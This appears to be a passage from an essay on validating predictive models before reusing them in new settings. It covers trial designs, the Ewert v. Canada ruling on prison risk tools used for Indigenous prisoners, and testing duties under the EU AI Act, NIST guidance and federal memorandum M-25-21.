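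Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off, and the social workers need to keep making their own lists so that they can go back to using them if that happens. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for arrangements like these in hospitals but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice. Upkeep can be a reason to withdraw a model, as it was for Durham's custody tool.

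### When full testing is impossible

A test can be worth running even though it delays a model that would probably help. Suppose the council thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model will save two households a year and a 20 per cent chance that it will lose four, for instance by drawing visits away from carers who need them. If the council adopts the model at once, it can expect to save 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 households a year, or 4 over five years. If it spends the first year on a test that reliably separates the two cases, and then uses the model only if it helps, it can expect to save 0.8 × 2 × 4 = 6.4 households over the five years.

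Testing is therefore worthwhile even though the model is probably good. It would not be worthwhile if the council would use the model for less than two years, or if it would notice the losses quickly and stop. If a tool is very likely to help and its errors are easy to reverse, an organisation can introduce it in stages and choose at random which teams get it first. The later teams are then the comparison group, and nobody waits longer than the rollout would have taken anyway.

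Rare outcomes are harder to test for because the test data contain few of them. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil-war model with a reported AUC of 0.85, whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than its rivals. Similarly, an organisation that sees no serious failure in 300 uses can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. That may be acceptable if the model is used for a leaflet, but not if it is used for a weapon. Researchers can study more common warning signs instead, but they then need evidence that those signs predict the rare outcome.

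Trials also raise ethical questions. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that a model in a silent trial may produce a useful warning about a patient without any doctor seeing it, which complicates consent. One solution is to agree in advance on a risk level at which an independent person will review the prediction and can intervene.

If a field trial is too expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if people had followed the model. This works only if staff sometimes did what the model would have recommended in similar cases. Among past households on the model's list, the council could compare those that received visits with those that didn't. But social workers chose whom to visit, perhaps for reasons missing from the records, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of visits.

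In war and diplomacy, even a silent trial usually isn't possible, because crises are rare. Analysts can still check the model's assumptions, compare its advice with that of simple rules, and change one detail of a scenario at a time to see whether the advice changes for a defensible reason. A model that fails these checks is unfit for use, but passing them doesn't show that its advice is good.

The evidence an organisation can gather should limit what it does with the model.

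| Strongest evidence available | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A correspondence table with no serious gaps | Paying for further tests, or suggesting ideas that people can check in another way |
| Good results in the source domain only | Refitting the model to target data |
| Good results in held-out domains like the target | A silent trial, or cheap and reversible uses with monitoring |
| A successful silent trial | Use as a second opinion, without a claim that it improves results |
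| A successful controlled trial | A claim of benefit in similar places, for as long as monitoring supports it |

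## What courts, laws and standards require

Most organisations can reuse a model without running any of these tests. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what a public body owes the people it assesses when it skips such tests. The case concerned scales that psychologists use to score prisoners, and did not involve AI. Researchers had developed the scales mostly on non-Indigenous people, but Canada's prison service used them on Indigenous prisoners too.

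### Five tools and an eighteen-year complaint

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began to complain that the Correctional Service of Canada was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. His case eventually covered five tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, though the service also used it to predict reoffending. The other four estimate the risk of reoffending: the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide for violent offences, the Static-99 for sexual and violent offences, and the sex-offender version of the Violence Risk Scale for sexual offences. Staff considered scores from some of these tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether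 to recommend parole.

The service admitted there were open questions about the tools and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was reviewing its assessments. Two courts ruled against him in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was still under way. When the rest of his case came to trial, there was no evidence that the service had ever finished the review.

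At trial, psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that cultural differences probably made the tools work differently for Indigenous people, but he couldn't say whether the effect was tolerable or severe. Marnie Rice, a psychologist testifying for the government, said the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The judge preferred Hart's evidence and ruled that the service had broken both its governing statute and the constitution. An appeal court reversed the ruling because Ewert had not shown that the tools gave false results, or were likely to.

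### Why Ewert did not have to prove the tools wrong

The statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant keeping accurate records, and that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only a stronger or weaker predictor. Seven of the nine judges disagreed. Justice Richard Wagner wrote for them that a score is information about a prisoner, and that the service must try to rely on scores that predict strongly. The government had also praised the tools as objective, which Wagner considered all the more reason to check them.

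Because the duty concerns the steps the service takes, Ewert only had to show that it had reason to doubt his scores and had not done enough about it, not that the scores were wrong. The service had known of the concerns since 2000, and research was feasible. It had already studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. Wagner also relied on a provision requiring prison policies to respect cultural differences. To keep using the five tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to drop them or change how it used them.

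All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, because they had not found that the tools were invalid. He won his claim under the statute because research was missing, but without that research he could not prove the Charter claims. To show that the service had restricted his liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools had no rational connection to predicting risk, and a tool that is less accurate for one group can still have some connection. To show discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools exaggerated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

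Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented on the statute. They thought that "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and that Ewert should have challenged individual decisions instead.

Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The declaration did not overturn any decision about him, and the judges did not restore the trial judge's ban on using his scores. Holmes Skinner (2018), in *Ewert v Canada*, calls the research "court-ordered", but the service had to do it only if it kept using the tools. She argues that if the tools prove inaccurate, the service should reassess every current prisoner it has used them to make decisions about. Under the ruling, each prisoner would have to go to court separately.

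### What later research found

Lee, Hanson and Blais responded to the case in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* by testing two scales on 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. The scales were the Static-99R, a revised version of a tool Ewert had challenged, and the related Static-2002R. The table gives each scale's AUC for predicting another sexual offence, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 2012 figures come from an earlier study that Lee and colleagues describe, which compared Indigenous men with all other men. The later figures come from Public Safety Canada's summary of Lee and colleagues' study.

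| Scale | Study | Indigenous men | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99 or 99R | 2012 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Static-99R | Lee and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R | 2012 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Static-2002R | Lee and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The Static-99R's predicted rates of reoffending also matched the actual rates for Indigenous men, while the Static-2002R's were too high. Lee and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported using the Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not the Static-2002R. Hanson co-wrote both scales but receives no royalties from them.

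The evidence for a difference in AUC between the two scales is weaker than these conclusions suggest, because the new Static-2002R figure comes from only 101 Indigenous men. If a fifth of them reoffended, a rough 95 per cent interval for the AUC would run from 0.47 to 0.75, so the scale could be no better than chance for Indigenous men or as good as it is for white men. On the same assumption, the interval for the Static-99R, based on 375 Indigenous men, would run from 0.59 to 0.73.

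*Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver and colleagues, 2024), a much larger review, covered 91 studies of 22 tools, with about 60,000 Indigenous people and 238,000 others. It found that most tools predicted reoffending moderately well but often did worse for Indigenous people. The gap was clearest for tools based on facts that can't change, such as past convictions. The PCL-R and the sex-offender version of the Violence Risk Scale, both of which Ewert had challenged, were among the strongest predictors and showed some of the smallest differences between groups. The prison service had developed the two weakest tools itself, and neither was part of Ewert's case. Some of the researchers whose studies supplied the data had also helped to write the tools.

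Tools can also underestimate risk. *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* (Coulter, Lloyd and Serin, 2023) found that 15 of the 19 items on a New Zealand scale met the test of measurement invariance. But Māori were more likely to reoffend than Europeans with the same score, so a single table for converting scores into risks would understate the risk for Māori. Wagner had warned that an unchecked tool might underestimate risk and endanger the public. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police watch, so some of the difference may come from policing.

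A tool that predicts accurately may still be unfair. Hill and Wolfe (2020), in *Ewert v. Canada*, point out that tools that predict reoffending rely heavily on facts such as work history and criminal record, which colonial policies have made worse for many Indigenous people. A validation study can confirm that a criminal record predicts reoffending without addressing that objection.

### What the prison service did

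The service commissioned the large review, but the federal prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, considered its response to the ruling far too slow. The ombudsman's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) found that the service had made no public response six years after the ruling. The service was still using the tools and insisted that they were valid enough for Indigenous prisoners. The ombudsman read the same review as proof that the tools consistently worked less well for them. The ruling can't settle this disagreement because the judges set no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups.

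The ombudsman also wanted independent research on the Custody Rating Scale, which the service uses to set each new prisoner's security level. The scale was not one of Ewert's five tools, and the large review did not cover it. According to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Systemic Barriers*, the Auditor General found in 2022 that nobody had validated the scale since 2012. Indigenous and Black prisoners were entering higher security levels at twice the average rate.

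Correctional Service Canada has since published its own studies of the scale. One, *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous men offenders* by McKendy, Woodard and Keown, found that men with higher ratings were more likely to be involved in incidents in prison. This supports the scale's ability to rank Indigenous men, although the researchers worked for the service. The service's *Summary of CSC advancement* says that a four-year project with the University of Regina on a culturally informed tool ended in 2023–24, and that the service then began to examine how to apply the results.

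The dispute has also returned to court. Law360's *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* (2025) reports that judges refused to let a group of women prisoners sue together over the Custody Rating Scale, but allowed the lead plaintiff to rewrite the claim as one of systemic discrimination and apply again.

### The older rule in testing

In 1971, long before Ewert's complaint, the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that researchers validate an interpretation of test scores rather than the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, applies this principle to each proposed use of a test. Anyone who uses scores in an unvalidated way must justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

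Under this rule, the prison service needed evidence that the PCL-R, a measure of psychopathy, could also predict reoffending, and that its scores meant the same thing for Indigenous prisoners. The rule doesn't always require a new local study, since evidence from sufficiently similar settings can be enough. It is a professional standard rather than a law, but psychologists' ethics codes can reinforce it. Lee and colleagues note that Canada's code requires psychologists to use methods suited to the cultural and social context of the people they assess.

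### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on the *provider* of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The high-risk list includes many uses in policing, employment, education and public benefits.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's data to suit the system's intended purpose and the people it will assess. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the purpose requires. Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure, including assumptions about proxies such as arrests. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a provider has taken account of the setting if it trained and tested the system on data from that setting. Using data from the target domain is therefore the safest way to meet this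 requirement, though not the only one. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before release, against measures and thresholds they have chosen in advance to fit its purpose. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own compliance.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes an AI system's purpose can become its legal provider. Suppose a police force takes a marketing model that predicts what customers will buy and uses it, alongside criminal records, to assess who will reoffend. The new purpose makes the model high-risk, so the police force becomes the provider and takes on the duties to supply suitable data and test the system. The original developer must cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Moving a system from one high-risk use to another can also make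 the organisation that moves it the provider, because a change of purpose can count as a "substantial modification".

Article 25 would probably not have helped Ewert. The prison service's purpose, predicting reoffending, was the same for Indigenous and other prisoners, so the duty to use representative data would have stayed with the original provider. A scale that a psychologist scores by hand also probably isn't an AI system under the Act. Transferring a model into a field that isn't on the high-risk list doesn't trigger these duties, however different that field is from the original one. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most of the wargaming and crisis advice described earlier.

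The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone borrowing a model therefore needs to check which date is in force. Older systems may have longer to comply.

### American rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. They should also measure its performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. The framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it, or record that it never tested a model in the new setting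 and use the model anyway. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it named concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change rather than these recommendations.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, a binding rule for federal agencies that replaced a memorandum from the year before. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and assess whether the data suit the purpose. If the vendor won't reveal the model or its data, the agency must test the system another way, for instance by sending it cases and examining the answers. Agencies had a year to comply.

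The earlier memorandum separately required agencies to look for unequal effects on different groups. The newer one includes civil rights in a general impact assessment, which makes it easier to miss a difference like the one Ewert suspected. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, and small pilots can be exempt. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, state prisons, city police or private companies.

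The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but it would not cover a language model that only advises commanders.

| Rule | Is evidence from the target domain required? | Who must supply it | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in *Ewert* | Yes, if there is credible doubt and research is feasible | The prison service | Bodies that the statute doesn't govern |
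| Testing standards | Yes, if existing evidence doesn't cover the new use | Whoever adopts the new use | Not legally binding in themselves |
| EU AI Act | Usually, through duties on data and testing | The provider, including a user who gives a system a new high-risk purpose | Military and national security uses, and most uses not listed as high-risk |
| NIST framework | Recommended, along with documentation of limits | Organisations that choose to follow it | Not legally binding |
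| M-25-21 | Yes, through testing before use | The federal agency | National security systems, states, cities and companies |

### Whether to make the evidence compulsory

Ewert's experience is a strong argument for a binding requirement. The service knew of the problem in 2000 and twice benefited in court from a review it never showed it had finished. A prisoner can't run a validation study, because the institution holds the records and decides who may use them. Unlike a company's customers, he also can't switch to another provider.

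One argument against requiring local evidence is that staff still have to choose a security level when a tool is withdrawn. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that structured scales predict reoffending better than unaided judgement. *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* found weaker predictions for Indigenous offenders but still supported using validated scales while research continued. A ban on every tool without local evidence could therefore leave Indigenous prisoners with less accurate assessments. Comparing the tool with staff judgement for Indigenous prisoners would test this.

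Small groups raise a harder problem. Lee and colleagues combined five samples and still had only 101 Indigenous men for one comparison. For Inuit women convicted of violent crimes, there may never be enough cases for a precise estimate. A strict rule would either forbid every tool for such groups or encourage agencies to accept studies too small to reveal a serious fault.

A requirement to take all reasonable steps deals with much of this, because what is reasonable depends on the stakes and on how much evidence anyone could collect. There is a strong case for making that requirement binding for decisions about liberty. But the slow response to *Ewert* shows that such a duty also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. M-25-21 formally has both, since an agency must stop using a high-impact system it can't bring into compliance unless it has a waiver.
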